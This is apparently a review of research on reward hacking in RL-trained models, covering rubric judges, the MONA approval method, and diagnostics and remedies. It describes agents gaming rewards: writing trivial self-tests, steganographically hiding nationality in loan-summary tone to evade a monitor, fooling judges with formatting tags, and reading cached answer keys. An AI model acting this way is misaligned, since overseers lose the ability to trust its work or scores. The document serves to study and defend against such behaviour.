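A rubric divides the judge's task into a list of weighted criteria, such as naming a drug's main side effect. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This gives partial credit and makes it easier to see what the judge is rewarding.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, report gains that held up on new questions. They generated about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was given the source passage, but the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was not. On questions kept out of training, the rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% after training on example answers from the same documents.

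That comparison rules out memorisation of the training questions, but it gives little evidence about whether the policy exploited the judge, because the same judge scored the answers in training and in testing. If the policy had learned a style that gpt-oss-20b overrates, the score on new questions would have risen too. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Benchmarks with fixed answers provide a better check, because the judge has no influence on them:

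| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

All four scores rose, so the policy probably learned something useful, but the evidence is weak because the results come from a single training run and the mathematics gains are small. The original model did no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, and some of the improvement could come from handling the format better. Gains of up to nine points on these tests also cannot show how much of the 46-point rise in the rubric score was real.

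*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check for medical and science questions. Three leading models from different developers, which played no part in training, graded the answers. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to count as met and measured the share that all three models rejected.

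With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. The judge's score kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or credited answers that matched the topic without checking the exact claim.

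When Mahmoud's team compared candidate judges, gpt-oss-20b, which Bhattarai and colleagues used, performed close to the stronger of these two. It agreed with the panel on about 90% of criteria, so it was probably not easy to exploit. But that figure comes from answers by an untrained model, and a judge's error rate can rise once a policy trains against it.

Training against a good judge can also make answers worse if the rubric is bad. After training with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when comparing answers using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

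Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics have the same fault as the footballer's bonus for touching the ball. A more accurate judge would still reward the longer answers, because they include what the rubrics give credit for.

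Less accurate verdicts can still produce a better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that answer yes or no on each criterion with judges that score it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the finer scores were less accurate in all four training settings, but a stronger model rated the resulting policies as better in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores produce fewer ties between responses, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward.

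## Can overseer approval replace the critic safely?

An agent that optimises over a short horizon needs an estimate of what happens afterwards. An overseer, such as a person or a trusted language model, can supply that estimate instead of a critic by judging how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic (short-sighted) optimisation with non-myopic approval, combines such judgements with one-step optimisation. This removes the agent's incentive to set up exploits that would increase its reward in later steps, but the agent can still gain by influencing the overseer's judgement.

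The team wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would earn that return alone. For example, it might block a camera and then do something the camera would have stopped. The fault is in the reward, so a more accurate critic would not remove it.

### The one-step and M-step objectives

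In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Under MONA, it maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Rewards from later steps do not count, as if γ were 0, so any foresight that training reinforces has to come from the overseer.

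A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response that it can react to, such as a reply in a conversation. To train a neural network with overseer approval, Farquhar and colleagues cut each run into single-step episodes, add the approval to the reward and apply the usual policy update.

MONA can also look further ahead. In the M-step version, the agent maximises the expected value of

r_I(s₀, a₀) + γ r_I(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^M r_I(s_M, a_M) + r_A(s_(M+1), a_(M+1))

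This formula replaces the critic's discounted terminal value in the truncated objective with undiscounted approval. It gives no weight to rewards beyond the horizon, whereas a low discount factor only reduces their weight.

Later rewards can still influence earlier actions indirectly. With M = 10, an action at step 0 gets credit for what the policy does at step 10, and the policy learns what to do at step 10 from rewards up to step 20. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than optimising over the whole task, but consider the effect hard to predict.

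### The incentive theorem

The argument for MONA's safety uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that quantity, to something that training maximises.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state, and each of those states affects a reward that the agent is trained to maximise. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent is trained to maximise only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it then has a control incentive on those two and on the state its action produces, but on nothing later.

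An agent trained on a human rater's approval can still gain by making the rater believe that an action will turn out well. But it gains nothing by using one step to make the rater easier to fool at the next, because approval of the next action does not count towards the reward for the current one.

The proof assumes that later states do not affect the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, those states do affect it, and the incentive to influence them returns. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a trained model could still pursue long-term aims that it acquired in some other way.

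### Approval compared with an exact critic

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can find the best policy for the full task if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under that policy. One step of optimisation is then enough, as it is with an exact terminal value.

A one-step agent that relies on an exact critic will act as the best policy would, which has been offered as proof that one-step optimisation can produce competent behaviour. However, the best policy here is the one that earns the most under the training reward. If that reward is faulty, the best policy may exploit the fault, and the one-step agent will do the same.

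For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and pays 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, and the designers want only one box in the hole. The agent can push a box in immediately, or it can step away, block the camera and push in two boxes, which takes 15 steps in total. The table shows how a one-step agent would score the two moves:

| Next move | Exact critic for the faulty reward | Approval based on the intended task |
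|---|---|---|
| Push the box in | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Step away | 1.85 | 0.97 |

The critic correctly predicts that stepping away can lead to a return of 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. The overseer expects the agent to come back and push in one box, which would take three steps and return 0.97.

New experience can correct a critic that overrates an action, but not an overseer whose approval is kept independent of outcomes. An overseer who revised forecasts after seeing which plans scored well would make fewer mistakes, but might also start approving plans that exploit the reward. Because approval serves as a reward, the policy can exploit an overseer's mistakes as it does those of a learned judge.

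Farquhar and colleagues describe six sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of the approval | What the agent can still exploit |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Misjudgements of the action |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Misjudgements, across a wider range of plans |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | Forecasts of a high reward that do not reveal how the agent will earn it |
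| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The overseer's actions, if the agent can nudge them towards a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Everything that ordinary training can exploit |

The first source is very restrictive because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. The team expects the second source to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is usually easier than producing one.

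### Tests that the agent writes itself

Two of the three main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the first experiment, the agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and checked the code against separate, high-quality tests not used in training.

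After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. This code passed every test and was eight characters shorter than code that sorted the list, which reduced the penalty by 0.016. Later, the agent returned a constant.

The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on the separate tests. Training did not reward its test-writing step for making the code easier to write, so it created no incentive to write trivial tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

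The team had told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect code, because it was already well trained on such problems and training would otherwise have taught it little. This makes the experiment less like normal development, but both methods started from the same behaviour.

### Hidden information in loan summaries

In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

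The ordinary agent exceeded that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It hid each applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent presented these figures favourably when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little money to spare when the same application described her as English.

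To confirm the cause, the team changed the nationality in the applications and kept everything else the same, including the correct decision. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed close to 0.4. Each method had five runs.

In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone, so the penalty was not the main cause of the concealment. The team suspects that the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality and that this affected what it tried during training.

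The ordinary agent's exploit also changed over time. Early summaries could lead a frozen copy of the original model to make the rewarded decision. Later, the agent read its own summaries better than the frozen copy did, so the exploit then depended on coordination between the two steps.

These experiments support MONA's explanation of multi-step reward hacking, but they do not test whether approval protects against critic error. Although both methods trained a critic alongside the policy, the ordinary agents' exploits earned high rewards and did not depend on errors in the critic's value estimates.

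The team also tested an auction between two agents, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried such deals but never settled on one, so the comparison with MONA was inconclusive.

### Longer horizons in Camera Dropbox

The earlier example with the two boxes comes from Camera Dropbox, in which an agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid for up to 50 steps. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's policy exactly instead of training a network, so they could vary the horizon without adding critic error.

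The approval came from the value function of a policy that was optimal for the intended reward. That reward is 1 for the first box pushed in and −1 for each further box. With a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box. With a longer horizon and the same approval, it learned to block the camera and push in both boxes.

They then added Gaussian noise to the approval. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking, but a designer would have to know which ones. When the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe because the exploit took more steps. In a real task, designers would not know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes.

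With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval. Short-sightedness therefore prevented the exploit, and approval mainly helped the agent complete the task. The experiment does not cleanly test the M-step formula because it added approval to the reward at every step, so agents with longer horizons summed several approvals.

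A longer horizon does not always increase the return. In one three-step problem, constructed as an example, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible return, while one looking two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent could similarly take the first part of a hack by luck, because it looks good for other reasons, and then complete the hack.

Another test used PPO to train a neural network that always hacked at the start of training. MONA taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch took. This shows that MONA removes the reward for hacking, rather than merely preventing the agent from discovering the exploit.

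The approval in the Camera Dropbox experiment came from a correct specification of what the designers wanted. Designers who could write such a specification could train on it directly, so the experiment shows how the horizon affects hacking, but not whether a real overseer could provide such approval.

### Approval from a frozen model

An overseer could avoid forecasting by letting a frozen model finish the task and using the result as the approval. The agent could not coordinate with its own future behaviour, because the frozen model never learns. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. The agent wrote the summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

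The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the frozen model's decisions followed it, although the model had not been trained to do this. Changing the nationality in the applications confirmed that nationality affected the decisions.

On average, this approval equals what an exact critic for the frozen model would predict. The exploit therefore needed only a faulty reward and an approval that depended on how much of that reward the summary led to. It did not require a long optimisation horizon or any critic error. The same would happen if the approval came from a critic trained on the frozen model's results.

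### A learned approval model

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with a learned one. For comparison, Heath used result files that the original team had released from its PPO runs:

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the intended task | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

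The first two columns confirm what the released files contain, but they don't come from an independent rerun of the training. The third column comes from Heath's own experiments.

The learned approval came from two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to an intended run, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a run with hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Labelling the training examples required knowing what the hack looked like. MONA is meant to work even when the overseer cannot recognise a hack, so this test is easier than the situation MONA is designed for.

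The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety because the agent rarely accomplished anything. Its average return under the intended reward was −0.363, and an episode that uses all 50 steps without success has a return of −0.5. The best run trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes, whereas the original PPO runs lasted about a million steps. Most settings also had only one run.

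Heath acknowledges that longer training could lead to either competence or hacking. The experiments therefore do not test whether learned approval withstands strong optimisation. A useful test would be to train the agent until it could do the task reliably, then check whether it had found actions that the classifiers overrate.

### How much performance does MONA give up?

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than one that optimises it directly. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

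Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss. They argue that when nobody can check incomprehensible strategies, it may be better to give up some good ones to avoid the harmful ones. They also prove that if the approval equals the exact value of the next state under an expert's policy, MONA earns at least as much as the expert. MONA could therefore do better than imitation, but the guarantee requires an exact value function, which a human forecast will not match. If that value function is based on a faulty reward, improvements that exploit the fault also satisfy the guarantee.

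Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expects much greater drawbacks once AI systems become capable of transforming society. He compares the agent to an employee who, before sending each email, believes that the world is about to end and that only the boss's opinion of the email will matter. This employee doesn't care whether the project succeeds. If a good decision depends on everything learned during a long project, the overseer may have to redo much of the work to judge it.

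The size of the loss depends partly on how well an overseer can predict results. Ordinary training can reward an email based on the reply it gets, whereas MONA's overseer has to judge the email before the agent sends it. No experiment has measured this loss for a language-model agent on a long task, and both language-model tasks in the MONA study had only two steps.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended more monitoring first. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) notes that several sources have since observed exploits with more steps and more complex ones. This makes multi-step hacking a more immediate problem, though it does not show that approval would solve it without unacceptable drawbacks.

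### Exploits within a single step

MONA does not prevent an agent from exploiting its reward within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this because such code tends to be long. A chatbot can also earn approval within a single reply by flattering the user.

Designers can shorten steps so that the overseer can evaluate each one and no single step can do too much damage. More capable agents may need shorter steps. Letting the agent explain its actions helps the overseer judge complex plans, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also makes single-step exploits more likely. Byrnes expects these explanations to turn gradually into manipulation, and even disinformation where overseers cannot check the facts, but thinks this is much less dangerous than an agent that manipulates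 people into helping it escape.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step exploits are often easier to detect and that other methods can address them. One candidate is debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate reached higher peak accuracy than training a single model against the judge, and accuracy stayed high. The single model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

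Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also concludes that myopic training greatly reduces the opportunities to exploit a faulty reward, but that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

### Does myopic training itself make an agent safer?

In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has a high cost and no clear safety benefit. Part of the argument is mathematical. For any approval function M(s, a), we can define a reward

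R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M(s′, a′) among the actions in s′)

Suppose M is the overseer's approval of an action, and the reward R is M minus γ times the highest approval available at the next step. If an agent optimises R over the full horizon, its optimal Q is exactly M, because adding γ times the highest next value cancels the subtracted term. For example, if an action has an approval of 5, the best next action has an approval of 4, and γ = 0.9, then the reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 and the Q value is 1.4 + 3.6 = 5. One-step training on M and full-horizon training on R therefore have the same best policies, so a short horizon alone cannot make the behaviour safe.

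This equivalence assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its training signal. If tampering can raise future rewards, a full-horizon agent has a reason to work towards it, whereas a one-step agent gains only from tampering that raises its current approval.

Defenders of myopic training also argue that small mistakes in approval do less harm than small mistakes in a reward. If a designer accidentally gives one state a large reward, a full-horizon agent may head for that state from anywhere. A one-step agent takes an action that the overseer wrongly approves, but has no reason to seek out the state where that action is available. The argument is weaker if the overseer misjudges a whole plan, because the same misconception can then raise the approval of every step towards a bad result.

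Ngo also doubted that forecasts protect an overseer from manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To judge the opening, the overseer has to predict the rest, and a detailed prediction may contain the propaganda and influence the overseer. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but it might be too vague for the overseer to tell a good novel from a bad one.

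The loan experiment suggests a similar problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the reward would be high. Forecasts alone are therefore not enough to restore safety. The overseer also has to understand and approve of how the action would produce the result.

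Even with good approval, a model trained one step at a time may learn to plan further ahead. Byrnes argues that an agent needs expectations about the future to predict what an overseer will approve, and may develop preferences about that future as well. Training would reinforce those preferences as long as they helped the agent win approval, but they could lead to harmful plans in unfamiliar situations. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA cannot rule this out, because it removes the reward for multi-step hacking but not every other reason a model might attempt it.

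## How can exploitation be detected and limited in agent training?

A training score can rise because the policy has improved, because the critic overestimates the value of the states the policy reaches, or because the judge scores the policy's results too highly. To tell these apart, a team has to compare the critic's predictions with both the training reward that follows and a trusted measure of success on the same episodes.

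### A diagnostic procedure

At regular intervals during training, a team can run four checks:

1. Run the current policy, record the critic's estimates for the states it visits, and compare them with the returns it then collects.
2. Take a random sample of the rollouts that training cuts short, let the current policy finish them, and compare the final returns with the critic's estimates at the cut-off.
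3. Score the finished episodes with a gold evaluator that plays no part in training.
4. Score the same episodes with several critics or judges that share as little training as possible, and track how far they disagree.

The first three checks split the total error into two parts:

estimate − gold score = (estimate − training return) + (training return − gold score)

The first bracket is critic error. The second is reward misspecification, provided that the training reward and the gold score use the same scale.

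Suppose an agent works on programming tasks, and a learned judge scores the finished program from 0 to 1. Training stops each rollout after 20 turns and uses the critic's estimate in place of the judge's score. The team continues 400 of these stopped rollouts to completion at the start of training and 400 more at the end of each of two training runs, and uses hidden tests as the gold evaluator.

| | Start | End of run A | End of run B |
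|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate at the cut-off | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judge's score for the finished program | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Share that pass the hidden tests | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Critic error | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Reward error | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Both runs raised the training score from 0.52 to 0.80 without improving the programs. In run A, the policy exploited the critic, so training the critic on finished episodes should help. In run B, the critic predicted the judge's scores almost perfectly, so only a better judge or a different reward would help.

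At a pass rate near one half, the margin of error is about 0.05 with 400 episodes and about 0.2 with 25. The larger margin could hide much of the gap in either run.

### What each check misses

A critic's average error can be close to zero even when the policy is exploiting its mistakes. If the critic overrates a tenth of the states by 0.3 and underrates the rest by 0.033, the errors nearly cancel, but training still steers the policy towards the overrated states. Sorting the episodes by estimate and measuring the average error separately for the highest group would reveal this. These checks cover only states that the current policy visits, so a team has to repeat them as the policy changes.

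Running a truncated episode to its end shows what return the current policy would get from that point. A policy that has trained only on the first 20 turns may finish badly from a good position, so a low return does not prove that the position was bad. The check also requires an environment that can resume the episode, and the results must arrive in time to be used.

A gold evaluator misses any error that it shares with the training judge, as in the earlier experiment with fabricated refusals. Learned gold evaluators may also disagree with each other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two evaluators from different model families. The evaluators' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of evaluator could decide the result.

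Agents can also exploit tests with fixed answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which another model repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to raise their scores. Some agents read cached answer keys, and the pass rate was 100% when true capability was 68%. Wahi's remedies include canary cases, tests that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

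Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u specific to that judge. If these parts are independent and u has the same variance for all J judges, then

variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

One panel of five judges can disagree ten times as much as another and still have a far more accurate average. If the judges' shared error c has variance 1 and their individual errors u have variance 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08 and the error variance of their average is 1.02. If c has variance 0 and u has variance 1, the disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance is 0.2.

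We can't identify the error that all the judges share from their scores alone. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same.

Growing disagreement among reward models is still a useful warning that the policy has moved away from their training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained groups of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' accuracy on ordinary validation data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but their rankings of the policy's outputs diverged during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

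The size of the policy's gradient can also signal exploitation, and monitoring it takes little extra compute because training already calculates the gradient. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) saw the gradient grow when a policy began to exploit a language-model judge. They warn that gradient size could mislead if the judge overrates a broad range of similar outputs, because the score then changes little between them.

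### Four remedies and their conditions

Each of the main remedies from control tasks has a counterpart in language-model training:

| Control tasks | Language models | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy near the data | KL penalty towards the original model | Good behaviour is already common there, and scores are accurate |
| Use the lowest of several critics' estimates | Combine several reward models | Their errors differ where the policy goes |
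| Gather new experience | Relabel the policy's outputs | The new data includes overrated outputs and gives their true value |
| Count more real rewards | Check final outcomes | The rewards are correct and arrive in time |

### KL penalties

A judge tends to be most reliable on outputs like those in its training data. As the policy changes, Pan and colleagues note, the reward model has to extrapolate to outputs further and further from that data. A KL penalty limits this movement. If its weight is β, the best policy under the penalised reward gives each output a probability proportional to

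original probability × exp(score/β)

Suppose the original model writes good answers 100 times as often as an exploit, but the judge scores the exploit 0.5 higher. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, training multiplies the exploit's relative frequency by e⁵, or about 148, making it more common than good answers. With β = 0.2, the factor is about 12, and good answers remain about eight times as common as the exploit. The stronger penalty also limits real improvements in the same way.

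The penalty therefore depends on the original model favouring good outputs over exploits. Language models often do on tasks they can already perform, but may not on problems they rarely solve. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generation, notes that if two outputs were initially equally likely, only the judge's score decides between them. The penalty can also fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed.

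The evidence is mixed. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with the reward coming from either a language-model judge or an exact check of the answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| | Language-model judge | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
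| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. The penalty prevented this collapse. With the exact check, the penalty brought no benefit and reduced a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients. Training then favours policies whose scores barely change if their parameters change slightly. The noise in TD3's targets has a similar effect.

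In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a policy trained against the largest non-reasoning judge exploited it to a similar degree at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1. The two studies used different tasks, judges and models, so comparing them does not show which difference explains the contrasting results.

A penalty can also preserve exploits that training would otherwise reduce. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training made the exploit rarer. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled this effect and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only if the original model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

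*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale methods for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. These methods need it less because their rewards come from fixed rules. The paper calls KL control a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward.

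### Reward-model ensembles

Critics in control tasks usually start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree where data is scarce. Reward models often start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same labels, so they share more errors.

Ensembles have nevertheless worked well in some tests. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

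Selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers never lowered the gold score with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced exploitation but needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about reward-model ensembles using preferences from human raters. Models with different pretraining seeds made a better ensemble than models that differed only in fine-tuning, but taking the lowest of the models' scores did worse than other ways of combining them. Some errors remained in every ensemble. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long.

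Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the rules Coste and colleagues tested are limits or approximations of one formula:

−β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

For two scores of 0 and 2, the formula gives 0.95 at β = 10, close to the mean of 1, and 0.07 at β = 0.1, close to the minimum. A lower β therefore makes the ensemble more pessimistic. However, if every model overestimates an answer's score by 1, the result is also 1 higher at any β.

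Adding judges to a panel helps little if their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a panel of J judges is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their panels of four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56.

They also let judges pick from 32 answers to each mathematics problem. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge on average, and overstated answer quality less. None of the five other rules they tried for combining the judges' scores, including taking the minimum, reliably beat the mean. Only 3% of the answers were correct, so these comparisons rest on a small sample of correct answers.

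Even judges from different model families can share a weakness, as did the earlier panel, which accepted more than half of a trained policy's wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a policy on the average score of four evaluators, one of which was the policy itself. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising.

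### Relabelling outputs

New interaction can correct a critic because the environment supplies the real training reward. To correct a frozen judge, a team has to get labels for some outputs from a trusted evaluator and update the judge with those labels.

The chance of finding an exploit depends on which model's outputs are labelled. Suppose an exploit appears in one in a thousand of the original model's outputs. Labelling 100 of those outputs finds it 9.5% of the time. If training against the judge raises the exploit's share to one half, labelling ten of the trained model's outputs finds it 99.9% of the time.

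The usual remedy is to label the latest policy's outputs, retrain the judge and train the policy again, but every round needs new labels and another training run. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting the judge before the main training run. They first optimise a model against the uncorrected judge. They then label samples from that model, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs, and call this envelope sampling.

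One test used a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, provided trusted labels for eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's rubric.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
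|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight well-chosen labels prevented the exploit, but quality was barely higher than before training. GPT-5.6 Terra also measured the final quality, so the test would not detect errors in that model's judgement.

A second experiment used a judge that rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Using 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. The experiment allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimised policy exactly, so it shows the effect of sampling but not the difficulties of real training.

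This remedy applies to language-model training only where someone can label the outputs reliably. That is feasible for short notes but hard for an agent's work over hundreds of turns.

### Checked outcomes

Running an episode to the end and scoring the result with a learned judge avoids the critic's errors but not the judge's. Checking the outcome directly can avoid both.

Even a few checked outcomes can help. In another test by Rentschler and Roberts, a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with exact checks. After much longer training, the policy began to repeat its final answer and write empty justifications, and accuracy fell sharply.

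They then gave the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. A likely reason is that the policy used the same stock phrases on every problem, so losing reward on the checked problems discouraged those phrases on all of them. This method would not correct an exploit that works only on tasks nobody can check.

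The check must also be sound. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software substituted a default score of 3 out of 5. The default happened to be closer to the reference scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the change. Wahi's later system runs mechanical checks that can overrule a language model's approval.

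### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Keeping a policy near a trusted one can block real improvement along with the exploit. Suppose the trusted policy earns 10, the best intended policy earns 20 at a distance of 4 from it, and an exploit earns 50 at a distance of 6. The intended policy scores higher than the trusted one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below (20 − 10)/4 = 2.5. It scores higher than the exploit only if the penalty exceeds (50 − 20)/(6 − 4) = 15, so no penalty makes the intended policy score highest.

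Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a suitable penalty in four gridworlds, with two kinds of policy and two measures of distance. In 9 of the 16 combinations, they found no suitable penalty in any of the ten runs.

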